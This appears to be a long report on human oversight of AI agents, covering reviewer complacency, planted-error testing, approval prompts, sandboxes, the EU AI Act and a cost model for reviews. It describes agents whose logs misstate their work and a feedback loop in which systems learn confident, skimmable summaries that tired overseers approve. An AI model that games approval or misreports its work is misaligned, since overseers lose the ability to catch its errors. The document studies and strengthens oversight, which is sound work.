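Famous cases also leave out most of the occasions when a person noticed a problem and fixed it. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, helped them work out that they should switch off the motor pushing the nose down, and they landed safely. Investigators looked closely at that flight only because the next one crashed.

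## What keeps a human overseer effective

The third pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight had no flying to do and could concentrate on the problem. Organisations can't count on that kind of luck, but they can change the conditions in which overseers work. Researchers have tested remedies for complacency, automation bias, fatigue and skill decay, mostly in flight simulators, airports and laboratory decision tasks, but have tested only a few on people who oversee AI agents.

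### Handing the task back

*Adaptive automation* moves a task between the machine and the person during the work. To counter complacency, people do the machine's job for a while and then go back to overseeing it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation with three half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel while the computer monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did. Control groups left the task to the computer throughout.

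All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Both adaptive groups caught significantly more after the ten-minute interval, which they had spent doing work that the computer could have done. The experiment ended soon afterwards, so we can't tell from it how often people would need to repeat the exercise.

In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether switching between manual and automatic control hurts performance. They alternated the two every ten minutes and found no lasting drop when people resumed a task. But people could take over those tasks instantly, whereas a developer who takes over an agent's half-finished repair first has to work out what the agent has done. It would make more sense for the developer to do an occasional repair from start to finish, which would also slow skill decay.

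Handing the task back only to people who are missing errors saves effort, but it requires identifying them. The experimenters could do this because they had programmed the failures, and an employer can do the same by planting errors and checking who misses them.

### Planted errors

Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag for the screener to report. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe how the machine then shows whether the screener caught a fake, missed one or raised an alarm when there was no fake. Fakes make targets more common, which should lower the evidence screeners need before reporting one. The feedback also reveals misses that would otherwise look like correct decisions.

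Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who were better at spotting fakes also did better in the covert tests. For a screener with a 79% chance of finding a real item, a fake-detection score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a chance of about 85%.

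The fake threat images therefore measure a real ability. But the study had no group that worked without them, so it doesn't show that they make screeners better at finding real threats. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. The fakes were also easier to find than the items in the covert tests. A screener who suspects a bag and learns that it contains no fake may also wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

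Scoring individuals fairly takes a lot of fakes. A score's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Scores that have consequences for the screener should ideally reach 0.9, which by this formula takes nearly four times as many fakes.

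Few companies could collect that much data on the people who review an agent's work. If 3% of finished changes contained a planted error, a developer would have to review over 3,300 changes to see 100 planted errors. A team's overall catch rate is much easier to estimate. If a team catches 40 of 100 planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 40%, give or take about ten percentage points.

Anthropic's tester study planted dangerous commands in an agent's approval prompts to measure reviewers rather than to improve them. A company that did this routinely would have to ensure that planted commands never run and planted bugs never reach customers. It would also need realistic errors, because reviewers who only see planted deletion commands will learn to look for deletions and may still miss a program that ignores refunds.

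### Deciding before seeing the advice

Automation bias might weaken if people had to form their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, tested several designs of this kind, called *cognitive forcing*. In some, people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, and in others, they see it only when they ask. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. They most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

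People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. This is a serious objection because users can switch a feature off, as many Claude Code users did with approval prompts, or choose another product. An employer can forbid that, but can't stop people from typing whatever gets them past a question. It makes sense to use these designs only where a mistake would be serious.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another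 answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

The study's summary recommends the questions about assumptions. People who answered them accepted faulty work less often than people given the what-if questions, but not significantly less often than people given no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumption questions to less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful. These results give a company little reason to add either kind of question to its agent's plans.

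Those participants had already seen the plan, so they had not committed to a view of their own. Doing the whole task first would defeat the purpose of delegating it to an agent, but an overseer can first write down what a correct result would look like. For example, before opening the agent's billing code, a developer might note that a refund should cancel an equal charge. The note also gives the developer a test to run, which many programmers in the silent-error experiment lacked. Researchers have not yet tested this kind of commitment with agents, but it takes only a minute or two.

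### Breaks, rotation and practice

People check less well as they tire. Mackworth's observers got worse after half an hour, but performance can fall within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding, according to *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA. In one study of airport screeners, detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners moved to a different position about every 20 minutes.

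Airport screeners can rotate easily because a new screener doesn't need to know anything about the previous bag. But an agent's overseer may have spent hours learning what the agent is doing and why, and a replacement would start without that knowledge. Changing overseers between jobs avoids this problem. Breaks during a job help only if the agent can pause or someone else is watching.

Fatigue is only part of the problem. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so reviewers who never got tired might have done little better.

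Regular practice without the machine can help counter skill decay. Pilots and reactor operators must by law do a minimum amount of practice, and Ong and colleagues propose something similar for doctors who use AI. They also suggest "surprise breaks" from the AI, to test whether doctors can still work safely without it, and simulations in which the AI fails. Doctors' unaided work would give hospitals a baseline for detecting any decline in skill. But if the AI improves care, patients treated without it get worse care, which is a good reason to use simulations or past cases where possible. A software company can similarly have its engineers practice on old faults recreated in a copy of its code.

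### Fewer and narrower prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking for permission. In 31, approval prompts did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

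One remedy is to stop asking users to approve actions that can do little harm. A *sandbox* confines an agent to a restricted part of a computer. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. If one prompt in 1,000 had requested a dangerous action, and only harmless prompts were removed, about one in 160 would request one afterwards. Dangerous requests would still be rare, but users would have more time to consider each prompt.

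The sandbox needs the right boundaries, but an agent can cause trouble without crossing them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than the practitioners had asked. A prompt that appears when an agent tries to leave the sandbox would not catch this.

Another approach is to limit the harm people can do by approving prompts without reading them, which is more realistic than expecting them to read everything. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. With an ordinary prompt, that click gave a tool unrestricted permission. The study's design, ConLeash, kept the permission within a specific boundary, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. Neither this result nor the sandbox figure shows that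 users catch a larger share of the dangerous actions they are still asked about.

### Evidence beside the summary

An overseer who reads only an agent's account of its work can't see where the account is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an example with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One participant ordering food believed a log that listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two.

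Researchers built a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant screenshots and log entries. Twelve people then checked the agent's answers, half of which were wrong, using the new display for some answers and the ordinary one for others.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
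| Average time when they spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display but missed just as many, and were more confident when they missed one. The study is small, and participants could redo the task in their own browser, which may have hidden some benefit. The display's design may explain the results, because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had judged to be met, including those it had judged wrongly. Raw evidence probably helps more if people see it before the agent's verdict, or without the verdict.

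### Why explanations and training disappoint

When an AI explains its work, the overseer has one more thing to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task. An agent's statement that it "tested refunds" takes a second to read and much longer to verify, so most people will believe it without checking. A test they can rerun with one click is more useful than a written description of the testing.

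Training can also fall short. In Mosier and Skitka's 2001 study, teaching professional aircrews about automation bias made no difference. People can know that machines make mistakes without knowing which instruction is wrong. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to help either. Ghosh and colleagues found that people who knew generative AI better were less likely to revise their first judgement of its work. Training in the underlying task looks more promising, since skilled programmers caught more of an agent's silent errors.

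### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems reinforce one another. Nobody can test an agent in every situation it will meet, so people have to oversee it while it works, which takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task. But people who rely on an agent get less practice at all three, so they become worse at overseeing it.

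The evidence only partly supports the slogan. Attention fades during long sessions, and beginners who let AI do the work learn less. But the evidence that experts lose skill is mixed, and in the silent-error experiment, people with more experience with agents were no worse at checking them. Several of the studies behind the slogan also concern people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, rather than people who oversee it.

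The paper's most original argument is about training. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how careless approvals could make oversight progressively worse:

1. A tired overseer approves a plan because it sounds confident.
2. The developer records the approval as a success and trains the system on it.
3. The system learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
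4. Overseers find even less to question, and approve more carelessly.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval but want well-checked, correct work. *Let the Agent Do It?* supports the first step, finding that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust. If a system had been trained on the answers of Anthropic's testers, most of the dangerous commands would have counted as good examples. But nobody has observed the whole loop, and developers can break it at the second step by comparing approvals with tests or later audits before training on them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such audits.

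They also compile an inventory of remedies. The table covers the main ones and adds the evidence for each.

| Remedy | Tested with AI agents? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating between overseeing and doing the task | No | Better monitoring in a flight simulation |
| Planted errors | Only to measure reviewers | Airport scores predict covert-test results |
| Committing to a view first | No | Mixed results with AI advice |
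| Questions about the AI's plan | Only for writing tasks | No clear gain over asking nothing |
| Breaks and rotation | No | Attention falls during long or demanding sessions |
| Regular unaided practice | No | Recent practice predicts pilots' manual flying |
| Fewer or narrower prompts | Yes | Fewer interruptions, but no proven gain in catch rate |
| Automated checks before human review | Yes | Blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands |
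| Evidence linked to the agent's summary | Yes | Faster detection, but as many errors missed |
| Tracking whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | No, a new proposal | None |
| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as reviewers tire | No, a new proposal | None |
| Keeping reviewers separate from those who gain by approval | No | An argument from incentives |

Motivation matters as well as incentives. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to regrade every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They wanted a clearer role and a way to contribute something of their own. The resulting design advice is plausible, but Faas and colleagues did not test whether it helps overseers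 detect errors.

Tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues concede. They warn that employers could use the data to judge performance and that reviewers may try to score well instead of reviewing well, but they leave the problem open. One partial answer, suggested by the airport figures, is to report results for teams and not punish individuals, since most employers would have too little data to do so fairly. Some measures are also poor whatever the employer's motives. Time spent is easy to inflate because anyone can leave a review open for ten minutes, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that people could be active and feel vigilant without examining what mattered.

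Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This argument is sound, and decades of experience with autopilots have not made pilots immune to complacency. The second, that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up, is weaker because rapid change may also produce agents that need less checking. Flying became safer largely because airlines and manufacturers changed equipment, procedures and training, so organisations have to arrange for people to adapt.

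A harder objection to answer is that better tools may be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations depend on the judgement that heavy AI use may weaken, and that no display can cure exhaustion or give people expertise they lack. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support this argument for displays. It is much less convincing for tools that don't rely on the overseer's attention. An automated check blocked over six times as many dangerous commands as human testers did, and a sandbox or a delay on deletions protects the data even when the overseer isn't paying attention.

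## Responsibility and laws that require a human

If a sandbox and an automated check stop more bad actions than a person does, catching errors may no longer be a good reason to keep the person. But someone may still be needed to answer for a decision, hear an appeal, show respect to the person affected, or keep power in human hands. Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI agent to decide disability claims, and an official approves nearly every decision within a few seconds. How many of these purposes does the official serve?

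Answering for a decision can mean explaining it and putting it right, or it can mean taking the punishment. An official who has not read the file can only take the punishment. To explain the decision and put it right, they would have needed the time, information and authority to refuse. The person who answers for a decision doesn't have to be the one who approved it. The manager who chose the agent and decided how many claims each official would handle had more control over what happened, and can answer for those choices without seeing any of the claims.

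An appeal comes after the decision, so it doesn't require a human in the loop. The claimant needs a reviewer who can look into the facts and reverse the result. A reviewer who upholds 97% of decisions may be reviewing them properly if most of them are right. The official who approved the original decision is a poor choice of reviewer, because they would be judging their own work.

Respect is harder to define. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones, and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. An official who spends five seconds on a claim has not considered the claimant, and it would be more respectful to admit that a machine decided than to send a letter in the official's name that suggests otherwise.

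The last reason to require a human is political. Mitchell and colleagues trace one strand of the "human in the loop" idea to autonomous weapons, where a person has to authorise consequential actions. A government that needs thousands of soldiers or officials to carry out its orders has to worry that they will refuse, and replacing them with machines removes that worry. A veto can therefore matter even if nobody has used it for years, so a high approval rate is weaker evidence here that oversight is failing. But the people who hold the veto have to notice when they should refuse an order, and the institution has to be able to manage without the machine. Officials who approve out of habit and can no longer process claims by hand cannot use their veto effectively.

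### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps that were supplying more, and over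 a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the system but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse, but the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and its designers had left the operators to guess the water level. Elish observes that "human error" in such accounts usually means the operator's error, not the designer's.

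Rules can create a crumple zone by assigning blame to a person in advance. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish adds that under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the takeover goes wrong, as on Air France 447, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so the failure can only be the pilot's. A software company could similarly make users responsible for reviewing everything its agent does, however much there is to review.

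In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 crash of Air France 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000. A lower court had cleared both in 2023, as Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports, and Airbus (2026) announced a further appeal.

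The verdict is compatible with Elish's argument, because she was writing about public perceptions more than legal liability and expected crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public heard about it, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. So a thorough investigation can move the blame from the operator to the people who built the system, but for Air France 447 that took 17 years.

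### Green's argument

Elish wrote about accidents, and Green makes a similar criticism of laws that require human oversight. He surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them passed or proposed laws, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the EU's data protection law does for significant decisions. Others require that a person be free to overrule the algorithm. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person also understands the algorithm and weighs other relevant information.

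Green argues that people mostly lack the abilities these policies assume:

- A token signature is enough to satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions.
- Freedom to overrule helps only if people overrule the right decisions. Judges in several American jurisdictions often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.
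- Meaningful oversight relies on explanations, which can make people trust wrong advice more, and on resisting automation bias, which training does not eliminate.

His second claim is that such laws do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shift the blame to whoever operates it. Detroit police arrested an innocent man because a facial recognition system had misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and insisted that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Investigators could use such a system for leads only if they assumed that nearly every match was false.

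Green also criticises a 2016 ruling, *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This is a good objection to the court's reasoning about Loomis but a weaker one to its general rule, since a score can change the outcome of a close decision without being the only reason for it. A more serious problem is that judges may not know how much the score swayed them. In the coin-flip trial, the analysts repeated the agent's arguments but seldom mentioned the agent.

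Green puts the burden of proof on the institution rather than concluding that algorithms should decide alone. A public agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, no matter how accurate the algorithms became. For other uses, the division of work between humans and the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open tests and how much the decision calls for individual discretion.

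| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, an agency would also need evidence that they can oversee it and that decisions improve as a result. The welfare agency, for instance, might plant wrong decisions among its test claims and count how many the officials caught. An agency would then publish its case for using the algorithm, and could not start using it until a public review had approved it.

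### What a fallible reviewer can offer

Green's evidence is about past oversight, and better designs may work. He accepts that this is an open question and cites one encouraging case, a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The possibility of better designs does little to weaken his proposal, since an agency with effective overseers could show that they were effective.

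Another reply is that the burden of proof is uneven. An agency may keep relying on inconsistent or biased officials without justifying that choice, but must make a public case before it adds an algorithm. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants, so delay can hurt people too. A fair test would compare the proposed arrangement with the present one. With AI agents, an agency would also have to repeat its tests whenever the provider changed the model, because the earlier evidence would be out of date.

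Green's argument is weakest against a right to have a person reconsider a decision. He objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, that many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it, and that the reviewer may be no better than the algorithm. However, an appeal gives the reviewer a reason to suspect that decision. Suppose the agent decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong. If half of the people it wronged appeal, along with 2% of the others, the reviewer gets about 30 cases, of which 10 are wrong. The reviewer has time to read each file, and is less likely to miss errors when they make up one in three cases instead of one in 50. The ten wronged people who didn't appeal get no help, so the agency would still need to check a sample of the decisions nobody appealed.

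A hearing can also have value apart from its result. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics and context, and Danielle Citron's warning that automated decisions threaten due process when people cannot inspect or challenge them. A claimant who missed a deadline because they were in hospital can explain this to a reviewer and ask for reasons if the answer is still no. The reviewer may make a mistake, but so do appeal judges sometimes, and few people would abolish appeals for that reason. This supports offering a hearing to those who want one, with a reviewer who listens and can change the outcome, but it does not justify a hurried signature on every decision.

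### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal when Green wrote, became law in 2024. Its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products. The rules would normally not cover an agent that repairs billing software, but they would usually cover one that ranks job applicants. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

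Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. It lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

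| What the system must enable overseers to do | Difficulty found in research |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | People often miss rare failures in reliable systems |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Professionals who know about the bias still show it |
| Interpret its output correctly | People tend not to verify explanations that are slow to check |
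| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | People with this power often follow wrong advice |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | There may be no time to act, or no safe state |

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The checks must be separate because two people who look at the same display together tend to miss the same errors. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule might therefore not have helped the man arrested in Detroit.

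Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the AI Act mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of the bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. But how far overseers defer to the machine also depends on their workload and deadlines, which the deployer controls. Even if the provider displays a clear warning, an official with a heavy workload could still approve a claim every few seconds.

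The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for authority partly addresses Elish's concern, since it rules out an overseer who takes the blame but has no power to stop the system. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep its logs for at least six months, which could help an investigator work out what the overseer could have known. For the listed uses, they must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

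### What the Act leaves out

Neither article sets a catch rate, requires anyone to measure one, or limits how many decisions a person may oversee in an hour. Gan and Gan point out that the Act also does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could cope if an automated component became unavailable. By contrast, pilots and reactor operators must by law complete a minimum amount of practice. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can.

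The Act could have required deployers to measure their own catch rates, though a single required rate for everything from hiring software to medical devices would make little sense. Regulators may still ask for these measurements, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". If they did, the Act would come close to the first stage of Green's proposal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, loosened the rules on training. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Act still separately requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

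The same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers update AI agents often, so the exemption may often depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

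Lawmakers blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the European Union has already published an official paper on the subject, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). But following the guidelines or the paper does not give a provider the presumption of compliance. The remaining standards could still add what the Act omits, such as a requirement that providers test whether overseers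 catch planted errors.

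## How to decide how much oversight an agent needs

The AI Act doesn't specify how much one person can check, so anyone who deploys an agent has to work that out. They can require approval in advance, watch the agent as it works, audit its actions later or not review them at all. It is better to choose separately for each kind of action than once for the whole agent, because the same agent may read a file and then delete it.

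### Adapting a procedure from 2000

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a method for choosing how much to automate each of their four stages of a task. The designer provisionally picks a level of automation for each stage, then considers how it would affect the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill. Next, the designer considers reliability and the consequences of errors as secondary criteria. If the designer finds a problem at any point, they go back and pick a different level.

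Considering the person early helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that someone will cope when a reliable system fails. One US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard has a stricter rule, which lets designers automate a function only if this improves performance without reducing human involvement or situation awareness. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly every AI agent, since people use agents to be less involved.

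For agents, it makes more sense to start with the cost of errors. Nobody can make a plane crash cheap, so aircraft designers have to worry about the state of the pilot. But a company can often make an agent's mistakes cheap, for instance by having it work on a copy, and then it matters much less whether the overseer is alert. The adapted procedure has six steps:

1. List what the agent's access allows it to do, and the worst result of each kind of action.
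2. Make those results cheaper with copies, backups, limits and delays, and remove any access the task doesn't need.
3. For the actions that can still do serious harm, ask whether a person could notice and respond in time. If not, watching is useless.
4. Estimate whether each kind of review would prevent more loss than it costs.
5. Consider the reviewers: how many decisions they would face in a day, what evidence they would have besides the agent's own summary, and whether they would stay in practice.
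6. Measure the catch rate with planted errors, and measure it again whenever the agent changes.

A rough ranking of harm is enough for Step 1. Anthropic graded harm in real coding sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A ranking like this can separate the actions that need thought from the many that don't.

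### What a review is worth

The calculation for step 4 descends from Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, who proposed a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method takes the chance that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the costs of those mistakes, and how common failures are, and picks whichever has the better expected result. For a single review of an agent's action, the same reasoning says that the review pays when

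p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the reviewer's catch rate, L is the loss if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. In the last term, which covers false alarms, f is the share of safe actions that the reviewer refuses, and F is the loss from each such refusal.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs $10,000, the expected loss without review is $10 per action. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each action costs about $0.33 per action. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Leaving false alarms aside for now, review at that rate would save $1.36 per action. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5%, which would save $0.50, so even poor reviewing seems to save more than it costs.

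But even a review that is worth more than it costs is a bad choice if another arrangement works better. For each arrangement, the table shows the total per action of the expected remaining loss and the cost of the reviewer's time, based on the catch rates from the same study.

| Arrangement | If the loss is $10,000 | If the loss is $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $10.00 | $1,000.00 |
| A person approves each action | $8.98 | $864.53 |
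| Automated check | $1.10 | $110.16 |
| Automated check and a person | $1.38 | $104.80 |

With $10,000 at stake, adding a person to the automated check is slightly worse than using the check alone. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the check let through, so the person saves about $0.06 per action but costs $0.33. With $1,000,000 at stake, the same six refusals save about $5.70 per action, so adding the person is worthwhile. The person breaks even when the potential loss is about $58,500.

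The right-hand column also shows the limits of review, since even the best arrangement leaves an expected loss of over $100 per action when a mistake costs $1,000,000. If a backup cut the cost of that mistake to $1,000, the expected loss would be $1 per action with no review at all. This is why step 2 comes before step 4.

### How far to trust the sums

The example assumes a more harmful agent than most companies would keep using. At $10 of expected loss per action, an agent that took 100 actions in an afternoon would do $1,000 of damage on average. If fewer than about one action in 4,000 were harmful, it would no longer be worth having a person who catches 13.6% of harmful actions spend 20 seconds approving each action.

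False alarms also reduce the benefit. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of approval prompts. If all those refusals were mistakes and each took five minutes, they would add about $0.15 to the cost of each action. The reviewer who catches 13.6% would still be worth having, but the one who catches 5% would barely break even. The automated check also has false alarms. The table omits them and the cost of running the check, which Anthropic no longer charges to subscribers on its individual and team plans.

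The catch rates are the least reliable inputs, because developers may be more careful with their own work than the paid testers were. The calculation also depends on the assumptions that reviewers are no more alert when $1,000,000 is at stake than when $10,000 is, that refusing an action prevents the whole loss, and that a review takes 20 seconds. A company should probably measure its own catch rate and use that instead before relying on the result.

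Harm is also unlikely to be spread evenly across an agent's actions, and this matters more than the exact figures. Suppose all the danger in 1,000 actions lies in 20 of them. Reviewing every action for 20 seconds costs $333. Reviewing only those 20 for five minutes each costs $100 and gives the reviewer a much better chance of noticing a problem. This requires knowing which actions are dangerous, and sorting them by the access they use is more reliable than asking the agent.

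Skill decay also matters, and calculations for a single action leave it out. In the model by Gan and Gan, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the strong checker. It would add no cost for the two organisations with weaker checkers, because their staff already had enough practice. Whether the extra 15% is worth paying depends on whether the work could stop until the checker was repaired.

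Sheridan himself came to doubt that calculation could settle such questions. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that dividing work between people and machines will remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error". He was writing about designing large systems, though. Deciding whether to keep one approval prompt is a smaller problem, and the arithmetic is accurate enough to show when a review is off by a factor of ten.

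### Three agents

The figures for these agents are invented, but they show how the procedure works. All three belong to the company with the billing software.

| Agent | Approve first | Watch | Audit later | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits code in a sandbox | The finished change, before release | No | Not needed if the release review works | Edits and tests inside the sandbox |
| Changes the live customer database | Deletions and large changes | Only slow changes that can pause | Changes to single records | Reading records that aren't sensitive |
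| Pays suppliers | New payees and large payments | No | Small payments to known payees | Preparing payments without sending them |

**Code in a sandbox.** The sandbox contains a copy of the code and no customer data, and it has no internet connection. At worst, the agent can ruin the copy, which would cost about $20 of someone's time to restore. Even if one action in 100 did this, an approval prompt that caught 13.6% of these cases would save less than three cents per action.

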